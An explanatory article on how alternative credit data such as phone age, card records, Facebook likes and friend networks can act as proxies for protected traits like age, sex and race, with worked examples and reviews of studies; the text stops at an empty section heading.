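# Demographic proxies in alternative credit data: why removing protected attributes does not remove their signal

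## What is alternative credit data, and what counts as a demographic proxy?

Alternative credit data is information that lenders use to judge borrowers but that does not normally appear in a credit bureau's file or on a loan application. Examples include bank-account records, rent payments, the model of an applicant's phone and social-media posts. Lenders turned to such data largely because conventional credit scores require a history of borrowing, which not everyone has. According to *Alternative Data* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff overview, about 32 million American adults have no conventional score. About 7 million of them have no credit history, and the other 25 million have too little to be scored.

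The same data also carry information about borrowers' traits, such as race, sex or age. Discrimination law restricts lending decisions based on these traits, and lenders commonly leave them out of their models. A demographic proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which a person or a program can infer the missing trait.

Ruth, an invented applicant, is 67, widowed and living on a pension. She applies through a lender's app for a $2,000 loan to replace a boiler. She has paid cash for most of her life, so the credit bureau has almost no data on her.

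### From past borrowers to a decision

A credit model is built from data on people who have already borrowed. For each borrower, the lender has a row of features (facts it knew on the day of the application) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). An account balance can go straight into the row, but most alternative data must be converted first. Singhal and ElShazly (2026) describe the usual conversions in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a study for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. Mobile-money records become totals of money in and out, with measures of how much both vary over the year. The age of a SIM card, or the regularity of phone top-ups, stands in for a stable income.

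An algorithm then looks for the weights that would best have predicted the outcomes on file. In logistic regression, a long-established method, the model adds up the weighted features to get a number z and converts z into a chance of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a lender's model uses two features to compute z = −2.0 + 0.4 × (overdrafts in the past six months) − 0.05 × (years the account has been open). Ruth has had two overdrafts and has held her account for ten years, so her z is −1.7 and her predicted chance of default is about 15%. The lender approves anyone under 20%, so Ruth gets the loan for her boiler.

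Now the lender adds a feature from the app that records whether the applicant's phone is more than four years old. In this example, the feature has a weight of +0.5 and the other weights stay the same (in practice they would shift a little). Ruth's phone is six years old, so her z rises to −1.2 and her predicted risk to about 23%. The lender turns her down, even though her income and account haven't changed.

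Newer methods, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many small decision trees and can pick up interactions that a weighted sum misses, but they also produce a score. Lenders use the score in different ways. Some of the firms in Singhal and ElShazly's study let staff or fixed policies overrule it. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, automatically approves its smallest loans when a score built from mobile-money records exceeds 0.9 (higher scores are better). Other lenders have no statistical model, only a rule such as "approve anyone who has topped up more than $5 of airtime a month for six months".

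Lenders and researchers usually compare models by their AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen past borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Two defaulters and three repayers make six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of about 0.83. Halving everyone's predicted risk would not change the AUC, because it depends only on the ranking. A good AUC doesn't show which groups bear the model's mistakes. Researchers also use AUC for targets other than default. If a model uses only phone data to rank borrowers by whether they are over 62, its AUC measures how much the phone data reveal about age.

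### The Federal Reserve's three classes of data

In December 2019, the five US agencies that oversee banks, credit unions and consumer finance (the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC) defined alternative data in a joint statement on its use in underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms. The Federal Reserve kept that definition in its 2025 overview and divided the data into three classes.

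| Class | What it holds | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary cash flow | Totals and averages from an account, without the single transactions | Her average balance, the size of her regular deposits, her two overdrafts |
| Transaction-level cash flow | Individual payments, sorted into categories | Her electricity bill, her rent, what she spends at the pharmacy |
| Nonfinancial | Information not directly related to her finances | Her six-year-old phone, her Facebook posts, her schooling, the way she typed her answers |

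The nonfinancial class explicitly includes social-media posts, smartphone type, location and online behaviour. It does not name voice recordings, face images or typing rhythm, but they fit the definition because none of them directly concerns an applicant's finances. Most written text also fits, but text that records a payment, such as a bank's confirmation message, is financial information.

Federal Reserve staff clearly prefer the two financial classes because cash-flow measures have counterparts in a conventional score. Overdrafts correspond to payment history, which makes up 35% of a typical score. Regular deposits and average balance correspond to amounts owed (30%), and account age corresponds to length of credit history (15%). By contrast, a complex model built on nonfinancial data may contain variables that predict repayment mathematically but have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness".

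The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC had reasoned similarly in 2019. Cash-flow data concern the borrower herself and generally come from reliable records. She can give or withhold permission for their use, and the lender can explain to her how they affected its decision. The agencies asked for stronger testing, monitoring and controls where the risk to consumers is greater, but did not ban any type of data. They also saw promise in "Second Look" programmes, in which a lender consults alternative data only for people it would otherwise refuse. That design would have protected Ruth, because the lender would have approved her on her bank account data without consulting her phone data.

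Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, raised the worry about nonfinancial data before either document, in a December 2016 speech, *The opportunities and challenges of fintech*. She warned that education and social-media use might have no established link with creditworthiness and might be correlated with characteristics that fair-lending law protects.

Still, the three classes sort data by how closely they relate to money, not by how much they reveal about a person. *Keeping Fintech Fair*, a 2017 article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, describes a case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit, a credit-card company, had failed to tell customers it could cut their credit limits based on a behavioural scoring model. The model marked customers down for using the card to pay for things such as marriage counselling, therapy and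 tyre repairs. Those are transaction-level financial data, but a payment to a marriage counsellor is also a fair clue to someone's marital status, which is a protected trait.

### Which lenders use which data

Alternative data are widely used, but social-media, voice, face and typing data are not. The most detailed evidence comes from Singhal and ElShazly, who mapped 448 firms around the world that score borrowers with non-traditional data. About 82% of the firms mentioned transaction data, 32% mentioned mobile money or digital wallets, and 1.6%, or roughly seven firms, mentioned social media.

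These figures come from firms' public disclosures, mostly on their own websites, and Singhal and ElShazly could not check what data each model actually uses. A lender that reads applicants' Facebook pages has some reason not to disclose it. The mapping also counts firms rather than loans, and it leaves out most large banks and credit bureaus. Including them would probably not raise the share of firms using social-media data, though, because the fintech firms interviewed for the study described large traditional lenders as slow to adopt alternative data.

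Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. The Congressional Research Service (2024) listed browsing, device use, social media, and rent and utility payments as possible kinds of alternative data, but said that only some of this information was commonly used in certain types of underwriting. A 2024 survey by the data company Nova Credit, which Singhal and ElShazly cite, found that 43% of 125 American lending decision-makers used alternative data of any kind. The editors of Consumer Compliance Outlook still described many lenders as "exploring" such data in October 2026, when they reprinted the Federal Reserve overview as *Alternative Data* (2026).

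Surveys from companies that sell alternative data give a more favorable picture. In LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Global Lenders Turn to Alternative Credit Data to Detect Risk Earlier* (2026), 67% of lenders reported more confidence in decisions that draw on alternative data. The company surveyed 875 people in ten countries, but its announcement doesn't break the results down by type of data, so the figure is not evidence that anyone scores voices or posts. The company's *Underwriting Data Lexicon* (2026) puts online activity and text or voice analytics in a separate "emerging" class and labels it "Not currently appropriate for credit decisioning". *Speaking Alternative Credit Data* (Watterson, 2026), which LexisNexis sponsored, describes the class as lacking the approval of local regulators. That is too strong for the United States, where the 2019 statement doesn't list approved or forbidden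 data, and LexisNexis has a commercial interest in ranking rival data below its own. Still, a large data vendor would be unlikely to dismiss a class of data that its customers were already buying in bulk.

Social-media credit scoring was most prominent about a decade ago. The best-known case is Lenddo, which asked applicants for their Facebook usernames and passwords and computed a score from what it found there. Consumer advocates cited in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) say it refused people who were Facebook friends with someone who had repaid a Lenddo loan late. In 2017, Consumer Compliance Outlook was still relaying reports that some lenders checked whether an applicant's online network included people with poor credit. The 1.6% figure suggests that lenders have mostly abandoned the practice or never adopted it, though no survey has followed the same lenders over time. It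 continues in some places. Singhal and ElShazly name Zhima Credit in China, which uses e-commerce and social data. Researchers also remain interested. Some studies reviewed in *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) treat strong ties to past defaulters, traced through phone contacts, as a sign of risk.

Non-traditional data are now widespread in African credit scoring, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), because credit bureaus cover few people there and mobile-money services leave detailed records. Most of these records are financial, but lenders collect them from the same phones that hold borrowers' other data. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) reports from fieldwork that Kenyan start-ups practise "SMS scraping", which means harvesting the text messages on a borrower's phone.

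The evidence on the use of typing, voice and face data comes from a handful of named firms. According to Singhal and ElShazly's study, Vexi, a Mexican credit-card company, uses the way people type into its online forms as a sign of their integrity. Sub-K, a microfinance company in India, is piloting a system that transcribes recorded conversations with borrowers, analyses the words and images for signs such as emotional tone, housing conditions and possessions, and computes a repayment risk score. (Sub-K's 150,000 video "house visits" are a separate, established practice in which it carries out ordinary home appraisals remotely.) In Nigeria, BusinessDay reports, the software company Lendsqr is developing a voice and video model for people who deal only in cash, such as kiosk traders and minibus drivers. None of these is an example of a lender routinely setting credit terms based on how a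 person sounds or looks.

Banks use voices, faces and typing rhythm to confirm identity and catch fraud, so it is easy to mistake them for credit data. Consumer Compliance Outlook cautioned that validating data for fraud detection does not make them fit for deciding who gets a loan.

### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait whose use in lending decisions the law restricts. The main US statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the exercise of certain consumer-credit rights. A lender may not treat Ruth, a 67-year-old widow, less favourably because of her age, sex or marital status.

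As a precaution, lenders usually delete the protected characteristic, and sometimes its obvious stand-ins, before training the model, a practice called attribute removal. Singhal and ElShazly found that firms rarely use gender as a predictor and that most models are gender-neutral by design. They also warned that education, geography and device type can bring discrimination back.

Ruth's phone is an example. Suppose 20% of the lender's applicants are over 62, and 60% of them have a phone more than four years old, compared with 20% of everyone else. An applicant with an old phone then has a 43% chance of being over 62, and one with a newer phone has an 11% chance. The phone is a fairly weak proxy for age, since most owners of old phones in this example are not over 62. Other features can strengthen the inference. A monthly pension payment would be almost enough by itself to identify an applicant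 as over 62 (a simple proxy), while several weak clues may be enough only together (a complex proxy). Group information that remains in the data or the model after the protected attribute is deleted is called proxy leakage.

A feature that is a demographic proxy can still help predict default. People who keep a phone for six years may be shorter of money, on average, than people who replace theirs every two. The weight of +0.5 in the lender's model could reflect that difference, something about older borrowers in the lender's records, or both. Much of the argument over alternative data is about how to distinguish these signals, and the model's AUC can't do so because either one can raise it.

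Consumer Compliance Outlook describes the two kinds of lending discrimination that American law has traditionally recognised. One is disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, with or without ill will. The lender would be doing this if it refused Ruth because she is 67, or if it added the phone feature to screen out pensioners.

Disparate impact requires no such purpose. It concerns practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal outcomes. Suppose the lender added the phone feature only because it made predictions more accurate, but then refused a much larger share of pensioners than of younger applicants. Under the 2017 doctrine (a federal rule of July 2026 has since changed the law), the lender would have had to show a legitimate business need, which could include cost and profitability. Even then, it could have lost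 if another reasonable method would have met the same need while turning away fewer people like Ruth.

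## Why does deleting a protected attribute leave its signal in the data?

Deleting a protected attribute leaves some of its signal in the data because other fields also indicate who belongs to the protected group, which makes the deleted field partly redundant. For example, if Ruth's lender deletes her age from its records, it still has her pension payments, her six-year-old phone and the date she opened her account. Barocas and Selbst (2016) discuss this problem as redundant encoding in their law-review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*.

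Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, lists proxies as one of five ways an automated system could discriminate unintentionally. The others are the choice of outcome to predict, the labels on past cases, the collection of those cases and the selection of features.

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) points out that deleting race from the data guarantees the same prediction for two applicants who differ only in race. A loan officer who has met both applicants can't credibly promise that. But real applicants of different races rarely match on everything else, so the guarantee rarely applies.

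*How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, a set of lecture slides (Barocas, 2019), explains why it is hard to delete every feature that correlates with a protected trait along with the trait itself. Accurate decisions often depend on those features. It is also unclear how strong a correlation must be before a feature becomes worrying, or how relevant the feature must be to justify keeping it anyway.

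### Simple and complex proxies

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates simple proxies with 1994 US census data that include each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", 19,715 are men, so deleting the sex field would barely conceal their sex. The relationship field reveals much less about the sex of people recorded as "own child", about 55% of whom are male. A feature can therefore be a near-perfect proxy for some people and a poor one for others.

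Weerts and colleagues illustrate a complex proxy with a hypothetical school that admitted only boys until a certain year and then admitted girls too. Suppose 400 loan applicants attended it, 100 of them before the change and 300 after, and half of the later pupils were girls. Attendance alone is a weak clue to an applicant's sex, because 150 of the 400 are women, and age alone is also a weak clue. But an applicant who attended the school and is old enough to have left before the change is certainly a man. A lender that checked each feature separately would probably approve both.

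### How weak clues add up

Features can also form a complex proxy without any such interaction, just because there are many of them. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a lender holds a set of yes/no features, each present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Within each group the features are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another.

With one feature, the best guess is that people who have it belong to group A. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person from A ranks above a randomly chosen person from B, with ties counting as half. The chance that the person from A has the feature and the person from B lacks it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that both have it or both lack it is 0.48, which adds 0.24. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

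With n features, the best guess comes from counting the yeses, because every feature is equally informative. Members of A average 0.6n yeses and members of B average 0.4n, and the count has a variance of 0.24n in each group. The difference between a random member of A and a random member of B therefore has a mean of 0.2n and a variance of 0.48n. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive (counting ties as half). Once there are more than a few features, the difference roughly follows a bell curve, so

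AUC ≈ Φ(0.2n / √(0.48n)) = Φ(0.289√n)

where Φ(k) is the share of a bell curve that lies below k standard deviations above its mean.

| Number of features | 0.289√n | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 2.58 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 2.89 | 0.998 |

If the lender finds and deletes twenty of the hundred features, the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.995. The lender would have to delete ninety to bring it down to 0.82. (The bell curve is slightly off for small numbers of features, and an exact count for the remaining ten gives 0.81.)

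The effect on a single applicant is just as strong. Each yes multiplies the odds that she belongs to group A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. One feature moves her chance of being in A only from 50% to 60% or 40%. But if she has 60 yeses and 40 noes, the 20 extra yeses raise the odds that she is in A to 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1.

Real features overlap, however. An old phone is likely to have an old operating system too, so the second fact adds little to the first. If every pair of features has the same correlation ρ within each group, n features carry only about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred features are equivalent to about nine independent ones, which lowers the AUC to about 0.81, and adding more features can't raise that equivalent number above ten.

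So correlation limits how much a wide dataset reveals, but it also makes deletion even less effective. Removing twenty of the hundred correlated features lowers the AUC only from 0.809 to 0.807, because the other eighty contain nearly all the information in the deleted ones. Correlation can also add information when its pattern differs between groups, as with age and attendance at the school.

In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real data resemble a hundred independent features. They used the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race or ethnicity. They trained a model to predict race or ethnicity from names and home neighbourhoods, then added demographic details, insurance, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and treatments, for a total of more than 1,200 features. The AUC, averaged over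 six racial and ethnic groups, rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. The full model identified just 44% of Black patients as Black, up from 40%.

The extra records carried information about race, but mostly repeated what names and addresses had already revealed. Even with these records, models without names and addresses remained less accurate than models that had them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that redundant encoding depends more on particular informative inputs than on the amount of data. They acknowledge that leakage may be stronger elsewhere and cite studies that found this in other medical data. Models recovered patients' race from X-ray images with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. From clinical notes, models distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC as high as 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not tell from the same notes.

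Intuition is also a poor guide to which inputs predict a protected attribute. Gillis found that the ordinary inputs to mortgage pricing predicted applicants' race better than ZIP codes did, even though ZIP codes are the classic proxy for race in American lending. The data came from mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected, and included no alternative data such as phone or social-media records.

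### What a model does with the leftover signal

A credit algorithm is fitted to predict default, not to identify anyone's group, but it still gives weight to a proxy for the group if group membership helps predict default. A short derivation shows how much weight.

Let y be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if not. Let x be 1 if the borrower has a prepaid phone contract, and let z be 1 if the borrower belongs to group A. Suppose default depends on both:

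y = α + βx + γz + ε

Here β is the difference the contract makes among people in the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same kind of contract. ε is everything else and is uncorrelated with x.

The lender deletes z and fits a straight line to x alone. The standard method, least squares, sets the slope to cov(x, y)/var(x), where cov is the covariance (how far two quantities vary together) and var is the variance. Substituting the equation for y gives

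cov(x, y)/var(x) = β + γ · cov(x, z)/var(x)

The constant α drops out because it doesn't vary, and ε drops out because it is uncorrelated with x. This leaves the contract's own effect plus an extra term called omitted-variable bias. That term is large when the groups differ a lot in default and x is strongly correlated with group membership. It is zero if the groups don't differ in default or if x is uncorrelated with group membership.

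Suppose the contract has no effect of its own, so β = 0. The groups are the same size, and 80% of A but only 20% of B have prepaid contracts. 20% of borrowers in A default, compared with 10% in B, so γ is 10 percentage points. Half of all borrowers have prepaid contracts, so var(x) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. 40% of all borrowers are in A and have a prepaid contract, so cov(x, z) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The slope is 10 × 0.15/0.25 = 6 percentage points.

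Counting borrowers gives the same answer. Of 100 borrowers with prepaid contracts, 80 come from A and 20 from B. Of these, 16 from A and 2 from B default, for a total of 18. Of 100 borrowers without prepaid contracts, 20 come from A and 80 from B. Of these, 4 from A and 8 from B default, for a total of 12. The model therefore predicts a default rate of 18% for people with prepaid contracts and 12% for everyone else, although the type of contract doesn't affect whether anyone repays.

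The model predicts 18% for a member of B with a prepaid contract, although the true figure for her group is 10%. It predicts 12% instead of 20% for a member of A without one. On average, it predicts 16.8% for A and 13.2% for B, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain after z is deleted.

The surviving share, 36% here, equals the share of the variation in z that the remaining features can explain, provided those features have no effect of their own. A weighted sum of n independent 60/40 features, like those in the earlier example, can explain n/(n + 24) of that variation. One such feature would preserve 0.4 of the 10 points, ten would preserve 2.9 and a hundred would preserve 8.1. Deleting twenty of the hundred would still leave 7.7. Decision trees and other flexible methods don't follow these formulas exactly, but they also use correlations with the group where that improves their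 predictions.

When a model has several features, each one captures only the part of the group signal that the others do not. A lender that fits the model with z included recovers β, the first step in a correction proposed by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor.

γ can be nonzero even if belonging to a group doesn't itself make people default. In Gillis's example, race stands in for wealth or access to credit, which affect default but which the algorithm can't observe directly. Economists call the use of a group to infer such hidden traits statistical discrimination. Poor measurement can have a similar effect. If a credit score counts mortgage payments but ignores rent paid on time, and minority borrowers are more likely to rent, the score understates how reliable they are.

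The recorded outcomes used to train a model may also be biased. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on past admissions. The program reproduced earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Loan default is a more objective outcome than admission, but lenders observe it only for people whose loans were approved.

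Some scholars, including the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), reserve the term proxy discrimination for the use of features that are useful because of their link to the protected group. As Weerts and colleagues explain it, an insurer would commit proxy discrimination if it predicted health costs from membership of a support group for Huntington's disease, because membership is informative only through the gene that causes the disease. An employer that judges applicants' qualifications by their vocabulary might reject religious applicants more often, if education both enlarges vocabulary and weakens belief. But vocabulary would be informative because of education, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination.

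This definition doesn't require intent. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that it also covers a firm whose standard algorithm picks the feature only because it improves accuracy. The prepaid contract in the example is such a case.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) objects to definitions of a proxy that depend on the outcome the model predicts. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, argues that these definitions ignore a feature's overall relationship to the group and make it a proxy in one model but not in another. A lender screening thousands of features has good reason to prefer a definition that doesn't change with the model. But a lender can't use that definition to tell whether a feature gets its weight in a credit model from its relationship to the group or from something else about the borrower.

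### Inference, use and harm

Arguments about proxy leakage often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The group can be inferred | The remaining features predict the group better than chance | The features have no connection with the group |
| The model uses the inference | Predictions change when the part of the data that reveals the group changes | The group doesn't help to predict default, or other features make the proxy unnecessary |
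| The use causes harm | People are refused or pay more than they would under a specified alternative | The alternative would treat the same people no better |

Weerts and colleagues, following Tschantz, distinguish proxy capacity, the ability of data to predict a protected attribute, from proxy use, a model's use of that ability. In their example, a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour accurately from face images, but a face-recognition system trained on those images doesn't necessarily use that capacity to disadvantage a racial group. A credit model may not use a proxy that doesn't help to predict default, and if its designers penalise complexity, it may also drop the proxy in favour of more informative features.

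Whether the proxy harms a group also depends on which alternative model it is compared with. In the prepaid-phone example, the average prediction for group A is 16.8%. It would have been 20% if the lender had kept z in the model, so deleting z helped the group on average. If the lender had used neither z nor the phone contract, everyone's prediction would have been 15%, so the proxy hurts group A compared with using neither. Within group B, people with prepaid contracts are worse off under the proxy model than under either alternative.

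Gillis warns that deleting a protected attribute can even widen the gaps between groups. This could happen when a feature signals risk differently for different groups. A model given borrowers' race could learn that a short mortgage history is a weaker warning sign for a group that mostly rents. Without race, the model must give that history the same weight for everyone.

### Reconstructing gender from credit-card records

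*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, January 2026) tested whether credit records reveal gender after a lender deletes it. The study used a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. It contains each customer's gender, age, education, marital status, credit limit, recent bills, payments and repayment record, and whether they defaulted.

The researchers trained models to predict default, then trained separate "attacker" models to predict gender from the other features. They tried twelve configurations, combining two kinds of model (logistic regression and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting), three ways of correcting for the small number of defaulters, and two sets of features (a purely financial set and one that included age, education and marital status).

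The attackers' AUC reached at most 0.65, which is only slightly better than guessing, and two of the independent 60/40 features would do as well. The paper's abstract gives 0.65 as the score for "purely non-sensitive and financial features", but in the results, configurations with age and marital status predicted gender better than the purely financial ones. The financial features alone must therefore have scored below 0.65, and Navya and colleagues don't report by how much. Age and marital status are also odd examples of non-sensitive features, since American credit law protects both.

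To find which features mattered, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. The credit limit and the latest bill were among the strongest financial predictors of gender, and both also helped predict default. Navya and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that gender leaks into credit decisions. But a credit limit can help predict default for reasons unrelated to gender, and SHAP can't separate those reasons from the gender signal. In the study, the strongest financial predictor of default was usually the most recent repayment status, which the researchers don't list among the predictors of gender.

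They also found that age and marital status contributed more to the default predictions for women, and education more to those for men. The model could be treating the sexes differently. The men and women in the data may also differ in age, education and marital status, which could produce the same result because a feature's SHAP contribution depends on its value for each person.

The default models passed three standard fairness tests. Navya and colleagues conclude that such tests miss hidden bias, but the results are equally consistent with the data revealing gender weakly and the models treating men and women about the same. Passing the tests isn't strong evidence of fairness either. The models were right 76% to 78% of the time, but about 75% of the customers didn't default, so a rule that approved everyone would have been nearly as accurate and would have passed the same tests.

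The study therefore supports a modest version of the claim that the group can be inferred, but only for one country and one set of conventional card data. It doesn't establish that the models used the inference or that women were worse off because of it.

### Unequal effects without inferring race

Even when a new model widens the gap between groups, proxies may not be the main reason. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage data to predict default with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, and compared how switching to machine learning would affect borrowers of different races. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch.

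The researchers considered two explanations. One is triangulation, in which the new model reconstructs race from the permitted features and uses it. The other is flexibility, in which the new model fits the true relationship between the features and default more closely, and the closer fit benefits some groups more than others.

An invented example shows how flexibility works. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the default rate depends only on debt. The rate is 2% for people with low debt, 4% for those with medium debt and 12% for those with high debt. A third of each group has low debt. In A, half have medium debt and a sixth have high debt. In B, those two shares are reversed.

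A traditional model limited to a straight line predicts these risks as 1%, 6% and 11%. A flexible model predicts the correct 2%, 4% and 12%. Switching to the flexible model lowers the prediction for medium debt by two percentage points and raises the others by one.

| | Straight-line model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for A | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Average prediction for B | 6.8% | 7.3% |
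| Gap | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

The gap grows by a full point even though the flexible model has not inferred anyone's group. Inferring it would not improve the model's predictions, because people with the same debt are equally risky in both groups. Deleting the group label, or every trace of it that isn't also information about debt, would change nothing.

Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the unequal effect in the mortgage data to flexibility and a smaller part to triangulation. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they report that machine learning widened racial gaps in the interest rates offered to people who got mortgages. But it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, and the gap in acceptance rates narrowed slightly. A Black or Hispanic borrower might therefore pay more than before, or get a loan that the old model would have denied.

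These results come from predictions and a model of the mortgage market, not from observing lenders that switched systems. They also use conventional mortgage data. Phone records and social-media posts may reveal more about race and less about a borrower's finances than a mortgage file does. If so, triangulation could account for a larger share.

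## What do social-media activity and device data reveal about an applicant's group?

Social-media activity can reveal a person's race and sex almost perfectly, even if the person states neither. Researchers know much less about what phone models, email providers and call records reveal. The main credit studies use such data to predict repayment and do not report how well it predicts race, sex or age.

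### Facebook likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, which users click to endorse a band, a brand or a friend's post. The sample was 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality.

The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, and entered a 1 for each like the person had. They then compressed the columns into 100 components (30 for traits with little data, such as sexual orientation), each a weighted mix of likes that tend to occur together. They predicted each trait with a regression on the components and tested it on people whose data they had held back.

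| Trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Black or white | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or straight (women) | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual age |

Relationship status was harder to predict than most of these traits, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.73, perhaps because it changes more often. The researchers assigned the race labels themselves by inspecting 7,000 profile pictures, and the 0.95 for race applies only to distinguishing Black users from white users.

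An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model scores the gay man higher 88% of the time. The paper describes this as being right "in 88% of cases", but identifying gay men in the whole sample is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men were labelled gay. Suppose the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flags 10% of straight men would then catch about 65% of gay men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 28 gay men and 96 straight men, so more than three-quarters of those flagged would be straight. A credit model can still pick up the signal, though, because it doesn't need to identify which applicants are gay.

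Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an openly gay page, such as one called "Being Gay". The model relied instead on a complex proxy built from many popular likes that are each only weakly informative, such as Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Even one randomly chosen like made the prediction better than guessing, and each further like improved it a little less than the one before.

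The volunteers averaged 26 years old, so the study is a poor guide to what likes would reveal about people of Ruth's age. Likes were also public by default in 2013, which made them unusually easy to collect.

Later work has extended the result to other traits and other records. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country's. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, and they improved predictions that already used socio-demographic variables. So likes contain financial information that a lender could legitimately want, mixed in with information about race and sex. (What the words of a post reveal is a separate question.)

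Kosinski and colleagues expected browsing histories to be about as revealing as likes. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. Personality is harder to infer. One meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social-media traces and the five standard personality traits. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) ranks demographic characteristics such as gender and age as the easiest to infer from digital footprints. Data that lenders use to measure character are therefore likely to measure demographics better.

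### How friends expose someone who discloses nothing

A person's friends can reveal their group even if the person never clicks on anything, because people tend to connect with others like them. This tendency, called homophily, occurs by race, age, religion, education, occupation and sex, according to *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (2010). Some of it comes from preference and some from opportunity, since people mostly meet others at the same schools, workplaces and churches. Lenders can infer a person's group from their friends equally well in either case.

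Suppose Ruth has a Facebook account with no birth date, photograph or likes. A data supplier could estimate her age in four steps:

1. It collects the profiles of users who do show their ages, along with the ages of their friends.
2. It compares the two age groups. Say 40% of the friends of people over 62 are also over 62, compared with 15% of the friends of younger people.
3. It looks up Ruth's friends. Ten of them show their ages, and five of the ten are over 62.
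4. It updates the odds. As before, 20% of applicants are over 62, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Each older friend multiplies them by 40/15, or 2.67, and each younger friend by 60/85, or 0.71. The odds end at 5.9 to 1, which is an 86% chance that Ruth is over 62.

The last step treats the ten friends as independent clues. If five of them belong to the same bridge club, those five provide less evidence than five unconnected friends would, and the true figure is lower.

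Ruth's own fields were already empty, so deleting them would change nothing. A lender could still infer her age from her friends' ages and her links to them. Hiding her friend list may not help either, since she still appears in theirs. To block the inference, a lender would have to delete the links and every feature computed from them, including financial ones such as "share of friends who have defaulted".

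Staying off a social network may not protect a person's privacy, because many users upload their phone and email contacts, which can link the network to people who never joined. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Schweitzer, 2014) used more than three million accounts from one social network to test whether it could build "shadow profiles" of sexual orientation for both users and non-users. The study concludes that disclosure is partly a collective decision, but it offers no evidence that any network actually builds such profiles.

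Social networks can also reveal a person's sex, even though many people have about as many male friends as female ones. In *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, Altenburger and Ugander (2017) found only a slight tendency for people to befriend their own gender in the Facebook networks of 97 American colleges. Friends' sexes predicted a student's own sex weakly, but the sexes of friends of friends predicted it considerably better, because some people, whatever their own sex, have friends who are nearly all women or nearly all men.

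For example, suppose half of the men and half of the women at a college have friends who are 80% women, and everyone else has friends who are 80% men. On average, both women's and men's friends are half women and half men, so the sexes of a person's friends reveal nothing about that person's sex. But 80% of women's friends are people who mostly befriend women, so a random friend of a woman's friend is a woman with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. For a man, the figure is 32%. Friends of friends can therefore reveal information about a person's sex, even if they have never met that person.

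### Credit scores based on friends and likes

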